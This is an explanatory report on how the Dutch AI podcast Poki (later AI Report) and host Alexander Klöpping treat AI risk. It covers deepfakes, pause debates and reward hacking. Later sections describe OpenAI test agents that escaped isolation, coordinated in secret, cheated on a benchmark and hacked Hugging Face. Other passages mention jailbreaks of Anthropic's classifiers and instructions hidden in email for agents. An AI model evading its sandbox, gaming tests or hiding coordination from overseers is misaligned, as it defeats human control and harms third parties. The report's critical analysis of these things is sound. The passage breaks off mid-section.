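# How the Dutch podcast Poki discusses AI risk and existential safety

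## What is Poki, and what record is there of its views on AI risk?

Poki is a weekly Dutch podcast about artificial intelligence (AI). Wietse Hage and Alexander Klöpping, a technology entrepreneur and television commentator, have made it since June 2023. The name is short for *Podcast over Kunstmatige Intelligentie*, "podcast about artificial intelligence". The hosts discuss the latest news, explain new tools and speculate about where the technology is going. The show has a large audience for a specialist subject. In February 2026 it ranked first in Apple's Dutch technology chart and 42nd among all podcasts in the Netherlands, according to *AI Report*, an entry in Rephonic's podcast directory.

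The show has run since 14 June 2023, according to Pod Engine, another directory. By February 2026, Rephonic listed 119 episodes. An older entry, My Podcast Data's *Poki*, lists 65, released about every nine days and averaging 67 minutes. One Rephonic reviewer gave the show two stars and promised to return when episodes were back to forty minutes.

The podcast changed its name from Poki to AI Report in early 2025. My Podcast Data's entry still uses the old name, and at one episode every nine days, the sixty-fifth would date from around January 2025. By 20 March 2025, episode titles in Podric, a third directory, end in "AI Report". The new name probably came from the makers' existing newsletter, also called AI Report. DEPT, a digital agency that sponsors the show, still uses both names, introducing it as "AI Report (aka Poki)".

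The show's description of itself changed too. In the older version, the hosts "philosophise and try to look into the future" while keeping a sharp eye on the present. The later version is more practical, saying that Klöpping and Hage make AI understandable, keep listeners up to date and translate big breakthroughs into practical applications. Neither version mentions danger. That means little by itself, since a podcast's standing description is two sentences of advertising, and the makers used the same wording in April 2025 and February 2026 whatever the week's subject was. Still, the omission suggests that most listeners come to learn what a new model can do and what they could do with it.

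The newsletter is also practical. It offers the latest AI updates and ways to use them "in your daily life and work", according to *AI Report*, its listing in the newsletter directory Reletter. Klöpping and Hage write it with Ernst-Jan Pfauth, a co-founder of the Dutch journalism platform De Correspondent, and the filmmaker Xiang Yu Yeung, who edits it. Part of it is only for paying subscribers. It passed 50,000 subscribers in January 2026, and the makers joked in an episode description that its growth curve was a perfect thermometer for the AI hype.

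### The two hosts

Klöpping, born in 1987, started an online gadget shop at sixteen and became known to the Dutch public as the technology expert on the talk show *De Wereld Draait Door*, where he demonstrated products such as the first iPad. In 2014 he co-founded Blendle, a service that sold individual newspaper articles. It later switched to subscriptions, and a French company bought it in 2020. He and Pfauth have made a podcast about media since 2016 and founded a publishing house in 2023. Klöpping also wrote the foreword to the Dutch edition of a book by Ethan Mollick, an American business professor, on working with AI. A guest on a podcast by VLAIO, the Flemish government's agency for innovation and enterprise, praised the book as fairly optimistic and free of doom-mongering. Since 2024 Klöpping has explained AI on another talk show, *Eva*.

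Hage has a much smaller public profile. On the podcast, he is the one who builds things with AI tools, and he often shows what he has made and how he made it.

It is hard to find a plain statement from Klöpping or Hage of how he sees his own role, such as journalist, enthusiast or explainer. Reletter's list of the newsletter's writers includes a line of self-description each for Pfauth and Yeung, but none for Klöpping or Hage. The closest from Klöpping is an interview in the newspaper *De Pers*, published by March 2011 under the headline "Ik ben geen autoriteit" ("I am not an authority"). He has also called his expertise relative. Those remarks were about gadgets and the internet, long before Poki, and he may see himself differently now. The show's promise to make AI understandable fits an explainer best.

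One reviewer on Rephonic enjoys that Klöpping plays the "unknowing interviewer" and Hage the expert. This is one person's impression, but it matters for reading the evidence, because an interviewer may ask an alarmed question on the listener's behalf. On television, Klöpping is the expert who answers. In September 2026 a group of Dutch AI specialists attacked his television work in an open letter in Vrij Nederland (*AI-specialisten*, 2026). They wrote that he had become the *techduider* of the Netherlands, the person who interprets technology for the whole country.

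### The ideas in dispute

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or leaves people alive but permanently unable to decide their own course, for instance under a dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm short of extinction, such as mass deaths or the collapse of vital systems like the power supply. Someone can take catastrophic risk very seriously and still think extinction is far-fetched. Most arguments about extinction concern AI systems that act against what people want, but a model could contribute to a catastrophe while doing exactly what its user asks, for instance by helping a terrorist make a virus.

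These arguments start from alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. During training, the system tries things, a scoring procedure rewards some of the results, and the system shifts towards whatever scored well. A system can therefore score highly without producing the result its developers intended. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a simple case in 2016. They had trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for the game's points, assuming this would lead it to finish the race. The program found a lagoon where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It circled there, on fire and crashing into other boats, and never finished the course, but on average it scored about 20% higher than human players.

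This is funny in a game, but the serious version is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The argument is roughly that a system pursuing almost any goal will usually achieve less of it if people switch the system off or change its goal. A system capable enough to foresee this therefore has a reason to prevent people from interfering, unless its training has made it accept correction. It doesn't need to hate humans or want to live. The argument is stronger for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, because they can act to get around obstacles. It is strongest for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, because people might then fail to notice the problem or to fix it in time.

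Critics object to the argument at different points. Some doubt that trained systems have goals in the sense the argument requires. Others accept that a system might resist correction, but expect people to keep control of the computers and network connections it runs on. Still others think the subject distracts from harm that AI does now. Asking whether Poki believes in AI risk is therefore too coarse, since a host could accept the point about alignment, worry about agents, and still find talk of extinction overblown.

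### The spring of 2023

Poki started just after this argument had reached the general public. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, as did Elon Musk. None of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, paused. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and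 nuclear war". Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Within days of the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that it focused on imagined future minds and overlooked what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data and flooding the world with synthetic media.

The first episode of Poki appeared fifteen days after the extinction statement, so there are no episodes from before the warnings became front-page news to compare with later ones. From the start, Klöpping and Hage were covering an industry whose own leaders had signed that statement.

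### What the record can prove

The best evidence of what the hosts think is the audio. Poki is a long, loose conversation between two people, and only the recording shows who said a sentence, whether he was joking, and whether the other host objected a minute later. The 119 episodes that Rephonic listed in February 2026 come to about 133 hours, at the older average of 67 minutes each.

Transcripts make those hours searchable, and Rephonic offers full ones for episodes of the show. A transcript is good evidence of what was said, but weaker evidence of who said it or in what tone. Directory summaries are less reliable. Pod Engine's summary of the 17 April 2025 episode gets both hosts' surnames wrong, calling them "Wietse van der Werf and Alexander van der Made". Software almost certainly wrote it, and a summary with such errors cannot support a claim about what either man believes. Directories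 can also disagree about which episodes exist. Podric lists no episode between 10 and 24 April 2025, so it omits the one Pod Engine summarises. Directories are useful mainly for finding and dating episodes.

The makers' own episode descriptions are better evidence, because Klöpping and Hage chose the words and they show what the two wanted to announce. In the description of 3 April 2025, on AI in watches and earphones, the makers ask whether wearing AI on our bodies will make us more dependent or more autonomous. This shows that they thought the question would interest people, but not which answer they favour. A description from early 2026 comes closer to an opinion. It is about a program that runs on a user's computer day and night, answers mail and orders groceries by itself. The makers call this promise "fascinating and frightening at the same time" and add that Hage and Klöpping have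 opposite reactions to it. Quoting only "frightening" as the show's view would leave out both the fascination and the hosts' disagreement.

Episode titles need the most care, because a title with the words "too dangerous" may only repeat a company's explanation for holding back a model. When OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 out of concern about misuse, newspapers ran headlines about an AI too dangerous to release, and many people who repeated the phrase thought it was nonsense. Someone would have to listen to a Poki episode to know whether the hosts agree with its title.

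A lack of alarming titles proves just as little. Podric lists six regular episode titles from 20 March to 1 May 2025, each with three subjects, and none of the eighteen subjects is about catastrophe. They include Chinese open-source models, Google's comeback and a "screenless phone" from OpenAI. The closest to a worry are "controversial applications" of a Google model and the moral compass of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It is fair to conclude that the makers did not use fear to promote the show that spring, but they may still have discussed existential risk in the episodes.

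Tone is less of a problem in the newsletter, AI Report, because it is written text, but authorship is harder to establish. The newsletter has four names on it, so a sentence can be attributed to Klöpping or Hage only if one of them signed it. Much of it is for subscribers only, including all four issues that Reletter lists as the latest, apparently from late 2024. Their subject lines are typical of the genre, with one mentioning a "shocking AI prediction" from OpenAI and another mentioning three must-have tools.

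Klöpping's television appearances are also separate from the podcast. He appears on *Eva* without Hage, in a short item that the broadcaster's editors have prepared with him or for him. The headline on the programme's page for his appearance of 10 September 2026, AVROTROS's *Alexander Klöpping over de gevaarlijkste hack in onze geschiedenis* (2026), includes words that could easily be mistaken for his. It puts "the most dangerous hack in our history" outside quotation marks and quotes Klöpping only as calling what happened "insane". Neither phrase is evidence of what Hage thinks, or of what the two of them tell their listeners when they have an hour to talk.

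## How do the hosts discuss catastrophic risk, warnings from AI leaders and calls for a pause?

Klöpping and Hage have repeatedly covered warnings about dangerous AI since January 2025. The episode titles and descriptions discussed below do not include either host's verdict on extinction, alignment or a pause. Unless a host's own reaction is mentioned, readers can conclude only that the show relayed the claim. Pod Engine has transcripts for 107 of the 132 episodes it counts, the latest dated 28 May 2026.

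### Early 2025: forecasts, safeguards and a race

One January episode was about superintelligence. A recent blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, probably prompted it. Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and that it was beginning to aim beyond that, at superintelligence. Another January episode was about Anthropic's forecast that AI would surpass humans within three years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI could be better than almost all humans at almost everything in two or three years.

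A host could accept Amodei's forecast of when powerful AI will arrive and be delighted, alarmed or a bit of each. Amodei himself has expressed both hope and concern. In an October 2024 essay, he predicted that powerful AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. In an April 2025 essay, he worried that AI would become that powerful before researchers understood how it works inside.

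The February episode came closer to catastrophic risk, with three pieces of news from a single week. Meta had published rules for when it would stop developing a model. If a model uniquely enabled someone to cause one of a list of catastrophes, such as the spread of a high-impact biological weapon, Meta would call the risk critical and promised to halt development until it could reduce it. If a model would significantly help an attacker but not uniquely enable the catastrophe, Meta would keep it in-house until it was safer. These rules mattered more at Meta than at most rivals because Meta let people download its models, and a company can't take back a model that thousands of people have copied.

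That week, Google had dropped a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the promise after staff protested against a Pentagon contract. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, defended the change by pointing to a global competition in which they thought democracies should lead.

The third subject was Anthropic's new safeguards, probably its "constitutional classifiers", which are separate AI models that screen what users ask Claude and what it answers. Anthropic trained them on examples it generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects, mostly about chemical weapons. In its own test with 10,000 attempts to trick Claude, the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to break a demonstration version, and four people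 got through all eight levels within about a week.

All three stories are about what people might do with AI. None depends on AI having goals of its own, so a host could dismiss loss of control as science fiction and still find Google's decision dangerous.

In March the hosts discussed a "Manhattan Project" for AI and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's warning against a race with China. A commission that advises the US Congress on China had recommended in November 2024 that the government fund an effort to reach AGI first, modeled on the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. Schmidt argued against this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), written with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

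The three authors argued that if the US tried to monopolise superintelligence while China was falling behind, China would expect one of two outcomes. Either the Americans would succeed and could dominate everyone else, or they would lose control of the system, which would endanger China too. China could tolerate neither, so it would have a strong reason to stop the project before it was finished. It could begin with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, might bomb data centres. Secrecy would offer little protection, because data centres of that size are hard to hide. The US would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese project. The authors expected this threat to restrain both sides and called it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

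The nuclear comparison is weak. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a government could easily misjudge how close a rival's software is to superintelligence. It might then attack too late, or attack a project that posed no threat.

Schmidt and his co-authors wanted the US to keep competing, for instance by making more of its own chips. They thought a voluntary moratorium was implausible because armies want the capabilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger it. A host could therefore agree with their whole argument without supporting a pause.

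Alignment came up in the episode of 24 April 2025. Podric lists its title with three subjects: Google's models, a speech model by Korean students and "Claude's moral compass". Three days earlier, Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic had published *Values in the Wild*, which almost certainly prompted the discussion. They used software to analyse 700,000 anonymised conversations that people had with Claude in one week. About 308,000 involved a subjective question, and in these the software identified 3,307 different values. The most common included helpfulness and professionalism. A few conversations showed values that Anthropic had tried to train out of Claude, including dominance and amorality. The researchers thought most of these appeared because users had tricked the model into ignoring its rules.

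This is a mild version of the alignment problem. The study is good evidence of how Claude treats ordinary users with ordinary questions, but the argument about loss of control concerns a system that could gain something by resisting correction. Very few of those users would have put Claude in that position.

### Early 2026: agents, timelines and a withheld model

By the next winter the show was covering AI that acted on its own. In a description on Rephonic, the makers introduce MoltBook, a social network only for AI agents, where 1.5 million bots had been posting for a week while their "humans" slept. They say the most popular post was a philosophical reflection on Claude as a divine being. Wiz, a cloud security company, found that only about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million accounts and that nothing stopped a person from posting as a bot. The network was therefore weaker evidence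 of machines organising themselves than the number of accounts made it seem.

The hosts had already disagreed about a related program, the one that runs day and night on its user's computer. This is the clearest sign that Klöpping and Hage differ about an AI risk, but it is unclear which of them was frightened. Hage builds things with such tools, which could explain either reaction. People who know these programs well may be enthusiastic about them, but they also know that the programs read mail from strangers, who can hide instructions in a message for the program to follow.

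Soon afterwards OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within 26 minutes of each other. The hosts joked that this was like Coke versus Pepsi, which makes the competition sound like a matter of taste. Many people who want a pause see that competition as the main problem, because a company that spends an extra six months on testing loses customers to one that does not.

Rick Lamers, a Dutch AI engineer, was the guest in an episode on AGI timelines on 12 March 2026. Any date he gave is his own forecast, not the hosts'. But Klöpping and Hage evidently thought the question deserved more time, fourteen months after the episode on Anthropic's three-year timeline.

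The most alarming title, "Anthropics nieuwste model is te gevaarlijk" ("Anthropic's newest model is too dangerous"), followed on 10 April. The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that Tuesday without releasing it to the public. According to RTÉ's *Fail Safe*, the company called it "strikingly capable" at security-related programming tasks. In a matter of weeks, the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities across several major operating systems.

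The danger is again misuse. A model that quickly finds unknown software flaws helps whoever has it first, because defenders can repair the flaws and attackers can use them to break in. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos to selected organisations so they could secure their software before others had anything similar.

The makers phrased the title as fact, without attributing the judgement to Anthropic. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model ("Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5", June 2026). "Too dangerous" was a defensible description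 of Mythos without such safeguards in April, but anyone who took it to mean that the public would never get a similar model was wrong within two months.

The title of the 7 May episode, "Anthropic: de laatste uitvinding komt in 2028" ("Anthropic: the last invention is coming in 2028"), is more careful in one respect, because it names the company as the source of the forecast. "The last invention" is an old phrase. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better successor, which could do the same, and people would never need to invent anything else. Good added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The title omits this condition, which describes the alignment problem.

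Three years from January 2025 is January 2028, so Anthropic's forecast had barely moved in sixteen months. A stable date is a better sign than one that always stays three years away, though it does not make the forecast right.

The makers open the description of that episode with a different subject, Klöpping's trip to Shenzhen. He returned with the "uncomfortable conclusion" that China's technology capital had changed from a factory into a magnet for research and development in all kinds of hardware. A venture capitalist there had told him about the city's humanoid robot startups. The makers rarely attribute an opinion on China to one of the hosts, and this one is quite different from Schmidt's. Schmidt feared what a government might do if it thought it was losing, while Klöpping was apparently uncomfortable with how good China had become. A person with that worry may well want other countries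 to go faster.

Three weeks later the main question in the title was whether everyone in the Netherlands should get free AI.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026, two warnings came from inside Anthropic within a few days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". NPO Radio 1's *Techexpert Bert Hubert over waarschuwing AI-topmannen* reported that a former Anthropic employee, evidently Coxon, had warned that AI could destroy humanity within ten years. Hubert, the technology expert in that item, was unimpressed by the week's warnings and found no coherent story in them.

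On 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. He warned that it might be only six months before rogue AI agents, acting in swarms, were able to seize control of the internet. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* also reports this warning. The Straits Times adds, in an AI-generated summary above its article, that more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government and that Altman supported a voluntary slowdown.

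Coxon and Amodei both thought the danger was serious, but Coxon gave up the work, while Amodei went on running one of the companies in the race and asked all of them to slow down together. There is a reasonable case for Amodei's approach, since a company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, but it also allows each company to wait for the others. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

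On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nieuws.nl covered the news for Dutch readers the same day in *Topman Anthropic waarschuwt voor te snelle ontwikkeling AI* (2026), under a headline about AI developing too fast.

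A pause in releases is much narrower than the pause in training that the 2023 open letter asked for. Withholding a model keeps it away from criminals and terrorists, but it protects less against rogue agents, because a company can also lose control of a model that only its own staff use. A host who applauded Anthropic's decision might therefore still oppose a halt to development.

Klöpping and Hage are not known to have discussed Coxon's resignation, Amodei's call or a pause on the podcast. Klöpping discussed the chance of human extinction on television on 10 September, according to the specialists' letter in Vrij Nederland, but without Hage and two days before Amodei's call.

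It is unclear whether the hosts have discussed Geoffrey Hinton's later warnings. In November 2026 Hinton warned of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, which would be a catastrophe but far short of extinction. In December 2024 he had put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%. One reason for his concern is that thousands of copies of a model can each study something different and then share what they have learned by exchanging the numbers that store it, which people cannot do. He also points out that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

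The same question is open for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, whose position is much more extreme. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems without being able to choose the goals that result. They believe a superintelligence built this way would almost certainly have goals incompatible with human survival, and that humanity would not get a second attempt. They therefore want an international ban that governments would enforce, if necessary by destroying a data centre that breaks it. They would consider Amodei's voluntary slowdown far too little. Because these proposals differ so much, asking either host whether he is "for a pause" would reveal little unless the question specified which one.

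### Differences between the hosts and over time

Klöpping's views are easier to trace than Hage's, mainly because Klöpping travels, appears on television and attracts critics. Apart from their disagreement about the program that never sleeps, there is little basis for comparing their views.

The titles became more dramatic between early 2025 and spring 2026. In January 2025 the subject was a forecast that AI would overtake people, and by April 2026 it was a model too dangerous to release. Much of this change must come from the news, because Anthropic did not yet have that model, Mythos, to withhold in 2025. Alarming subjects still did not dominate the show. Of the seven subjects in the three titles that Pod Engine lists for May 2026, only the last invention concerns a catastrophic risk. The others include Microsoft Copilot's improvement and the pope's interest in AI.

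The evidence of a change is better for Klöpping's television work. The specialists wrote in September 2026 that, until recently, he had always had a positive story about some nice new app. Their hostility towards him makes them more believable on this point, since they would have had every reason to mention earlier scaremongering if they remembered any.

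## What does the show say about deepfakes, misinformation and other present harms?

There is little evidence of what Klöpping and Hage think about deepfakes. No episode title from 20 March to 1 May 2025 mentions deepfakes, elections or fraud, and nor do the openings of the four early-2026 descriptions on Rephonic. Several episodes in spring 2025 covered tools that make deception easier, though. There is more evidence on other present harms, with episodes on armed drones, AI companions, programming with AI and the power of AI companies.

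### Generated images and cloned voices

The title of the 20 March 2025 episode mentions "controversial applications" of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which probably means the removal of watermarks. Google had just made the model's image editing widely available, and users soon found that it would erase a photo agency's watermark on request and fill in the area behind it. This mainly hurts photographers, who use watermarks to stop people from using their pictures without paying. But a tool that can erase a watermark can also erase a visible label that marks a picture as AI-made, and such labels are a popular remedy for deepfakes.

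A week later the show discussed "the image revolution of ChatGPT". OpenAI had released a new image generator two days before, and people were using it to redraw family photos in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. It was also much better than earlier generators at putting legible text in a picture, which is useful for making posters but also for forging documents. Within days, users were showing off fake restaurant receipts. OpenAI had relaxed its rules at the same time as the release, allowing pictures of public figures unless they asked to be excluded.

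The makers describe the generator enthusiastically. In the description of 3 April, they include its becoming free for everyone in a list of product news, but don't mention deception. That would have been a good moment to mention it, because free access also gives the tool to people who would never pay for a subscription just to fool someone. The hosts may well have discussed the risk in either episode, but they evidently expected listeners to come for what the generator could do.

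The episode of 24 April included an open-source speech model by Korean students. This was almost certainly Dia, which two students had released that week under the name Nari Labs. Dia turns a script into a spoken conversation, including laughs and coughs, and can imitate a person's voice from a short recording. The students prohibited using it to impersonate anyone without permission, but they couldn't enforce this because anyone could download the model and run it on a good home computer. A fraudster could use it to phone a parent in their child's voice. The Poki makers chose two appealing facts about the model for the title, that students had made it and that it was open source.

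The episode of 17 April may have dealt with deception more directly. According to a directory's summary, it was about AI-generated content in traditional media and what this means for authenticity and creative professions. But this summary gets both hosts' surnames wrong, so it is at most evidence of the episode's subject.

The Dutch general election of 29 October 2025 was the obvious occasion for an episode on election deepfakes. Days before the vote, the newspaper de Volkskrant revealed that two members of parliament for Geert Wilders's party, the PVV, were behind a Facebook page with AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans, the leader of the main left-wing party. Wilders apologised. It is unclear whether Poki covered the affair. It would be a good test of the hosts' views, because many people who saw the pictures must have known they were fake, and some responded with death threats anyway,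 a problem that labels and detection software do not address.

It is also unclear which remedy either host favours, and none would work in all these cases. OpenAI attaches hidden data to ChatGPT's images that identifies them as AI-made, but taking a screenshot removes it. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that publish a deepfake to disclose that it is one, but criminals will ignore this. A family that agrees on an emergency password is fairly safe from a cloned voice. Advice like that would suit a practical show such as Poki, but it would not help Timmermans.

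### Companions, programming, work and privacy

In March 2025 the hosts discussed AI as a therapist, friend or partner. The Dutch data protection authority had published its tests of nine such apps in February. It found their answers were often unreliable and sometimes harmful, and the apps hardly ever referred users in crisis to professional help.

Two studies published that March show why a host could be unsure. In a trial at Dartmouth College, people with depression used a chatbot that researchers had built for therapy, and their symptoms fell by 51% on average. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, although lonely people may use it more. The Dartmouth result is weak evidence that ordinary companion apps help, since their makers earn more when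 people keep talking.

Neither host's verdict on AI companions is clear, but the makers were interested in dependence that spring. When they asked whether wearable AI will make us more dependent, they assumed that people will wear it, so they were treating dependence as a problem to manage rather than a reason to avoid the product.

The programming episode of 20 March 2025 is the best evidence of how the makers weigh a benefit against a harm, because they advertised both. They use the title to tell people who can't program that, thanks to AI, a good idea is enough. In the description, they mention experts who warn that we are losing control over what we create.

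The worry here is that people will run software that nobody has read, which is a different risk from losing control of an AI system that resists correction. That same week, a man who had built a paid online service with Cursor, an AI code editor, reported that strangers were getting past his payment system and filling his database with junk. He had boasted of writing none of the code by hand. He said he wasn't technical, so finding the problem was taking him longer than usual.

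The makers attributed the warning to experts but gave the encouragement in their own voice. They apparently accepted the loss of control as a drawback of a useful product, or at most saw it as a problem to manage. If they had thought it a reason for restraint, they would probably not have told beginners that an idea is enough. They were still enthusiastic ten months later, in January 2026, when they wrote in a description on Rephonic that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had dominated the newsletter's statistics since December, "and not without reason".

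The main subject on 27 March was the future of work, and on 10 April the hosts discussed a company that had made AI compulsory for its staff. The company was almost certainly Shopify, a Canadian maker of software for online shops. Its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, had just told teams to show why AI couldn't do a job before asking for more people. Office workers could take that as a threat or as advice to learn these tools quickly.

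On 1 May, Poki discussed a subject called "AI recognises your beach", which was probably about privacy. OpenAI's new model o3 had proved startlingly good at working out where a photo was taken. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave it a picture of a beach with hardly any landmarks, and it named the right one. This ability is entertaining, but it could put people who are hiding from someone at risk. Poki's makers wrote "your beach" rather than "a beach", which suggests that they saw the privacy problem too.

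### Armed drones and the power of companies

Klöpping and Hage discussed armed drones in late 2024. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone with AI on board can lock on to a target while the link still works, then fly the last stretch by itself. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that this raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%.

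The pilot still chooses the target in this case, but the same technology makes it easier to build a drone that selects targets autonomously. In December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for new talks on such weapons.

Unlike a chatbot, whose harms are side effects, an armed drone is meant to do harm. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on who is using it and against whom. Someone who wants Ukraine to be able to defend itself may welcome the higher success rate and still want a ban on drones that select people to kill. The hosts' position on such a ban is unclear. They returned to military AI in February 2025, when Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

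Marietje Schaake came on the show in May 2026 to discuss the power of AI companies. She is a former Member of the European Parliament who now works on international policy at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center. That same month, she discussed America's approach to AI from a European perspective on *Scaling Laws*, an American podcast about AI and law (Klonick, Frazier and Schaake, 2026). In her book *The Tech Coup*, Schaake argues that technology companies have taken over government tasks and that voters cannot hold them to account. She wants democracies to respond with laws. The concentration of power was also one of the harms that Gebru, Bender and their colleagues said the 2023 pause letter overlooked.

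Schaake wants restraints mainly on companies, and the hosts don't necessarily share her opinions. But they did give time to a guest who thinks users can't solve the problem by choosing their tools well. Her argument also bears on whether everyone in the Netherlands should get free AI, a question the hosts raised in a title at the end of that month. If the government bought it from an American company, the country would depend even more on the businesses Schaake wants to restrain. A host who liked both ideas could argue for a European supplier, such as the French company Mistral.

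### Harms compared with practical tips

Of the eighteen subjects in the titles from spring 2025, roughly twelve are news about products and companies. Only the controversial uses of Gemini counts as a harm, meaning that the makers name a problem, and only programming without knowing how counts as a tip, meaning that they tell listeners what they can now do. The other four, which are the future of work, compulsory AI for staff, the recognised beach and Claude's moral compass, come close to a harm without naming one. Someone else might count a few subjects differently, for instance by calling the Dutch version of NotebookLM, Google's research tool, a tip, but product news would still be by far the largest group.

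Counting harms by title misses some, because the programming episode counts as a tip and the experts' warning appears only in its description. But descriptions also contain more advertising. The one from 3 April 2025 has two paragraphs about the episode and three promoting a lecture by Hage or Klöpping, a twice-weekly newsletter with tips and tools, and help for companies that want to start using AI. Its only hint of a harm is the question about dependence. Of the four descriptions from early 2026 on Rephonic, one includes the word "frightening", and another opens with an invitation to a masterclass.

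The newsletter features tips more prominently than harms. The headlines and subject lines of its four late-2024 issues on Reletter cover fifteen subjects. Four are tools or tips, and one, AI's energy use, is clearly a harm. The makers mention energy use in the same line as advice on how to search "smarter than Google", in an issue about ChatGPT's new search function.

Reviews suggest that the podcast's conversations are broader than its advertising. One reviewer on Rephonic considers its discussion of the social and economic context of technology a big plus, and another enjoys philosophising with the hosts about AI's impact on society. Both gave five stars, so they are hardly neutral, but a fan who only wanted tips would have had no reason to praise the show for this.

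## Is the show's treatment of AI risk serious, overblown or marketing?

The sharpest criticism of Klöpping followed a television appearance, not an episode of Poki. On 10 September 2026 he was a guest, without Hage, on *Eva*, Eva Jinek's talk show on the public channel NPO 1. AVROTROS announced that AI had for the first time hacked a company entirely by itself that summer, and that Klöpping would explain what this meant for the future.

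The fullest account of what he said comes from his critics in Vrij Nederland. They write that he talked about the chance of AI exterminating humanity and said some scientists even had a specific prediction. He described AI agents that were not allowed to confer but "did so anyway", and that got "into a panic" at the thought of people catching them. At the table he said that everything would happen at once and much faster. The critics chose the phrases that annoyed them, so they may have left out caveats.

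### What happened at Hugging Face

The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws in July. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, in isolated environments that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got around the isolation, shared what they found on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

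The test had 898 tasks. The 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they had read online that the scoring also checked how a model found it. OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in gained them nothing. OpenAI compares the behaviour with that of its boat-racing program from 2016.

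Klöpping's central claim was therefore correct. *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (O'Brien, 2026) quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who found it "mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously". In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents hacked a private company*, the independent researcher Lawrence Chan stressed that an AI did the hacking, rather than people with an AI's help. Klöpping's critics blur this distinction when they call the incident a hack that language models helped make possible.

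The phrase "with nobody intervening" needs more qualification. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the staff who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know what those signs meant. OpenAI began stopping the tests only after an alert on 19 July. It has conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios also reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

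The broadcaster's headline about the most dangerous hack in history is much harder to defend. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. By contrast, the NotPetya attack in 2017 stopped container terminals in Rotterdam and did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. The July hack matters because of how it happened, and OpenAI's term for it, a "warning shot", is more accurate.

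### The 10 percent figure

The letter in Vrij Nederland appeared on 18 September with eleven signatories, including Felienne Hermans, a professor of computer science education in Amsterdam, and the AI researchers Antal van den Bosch and Iris van Rooij. The signatories were tired of what they called "Klöpping-corvee", the chore of reassuring relatives and journalists each time Klöpping had been on television. They did not mention Hage or Poki.

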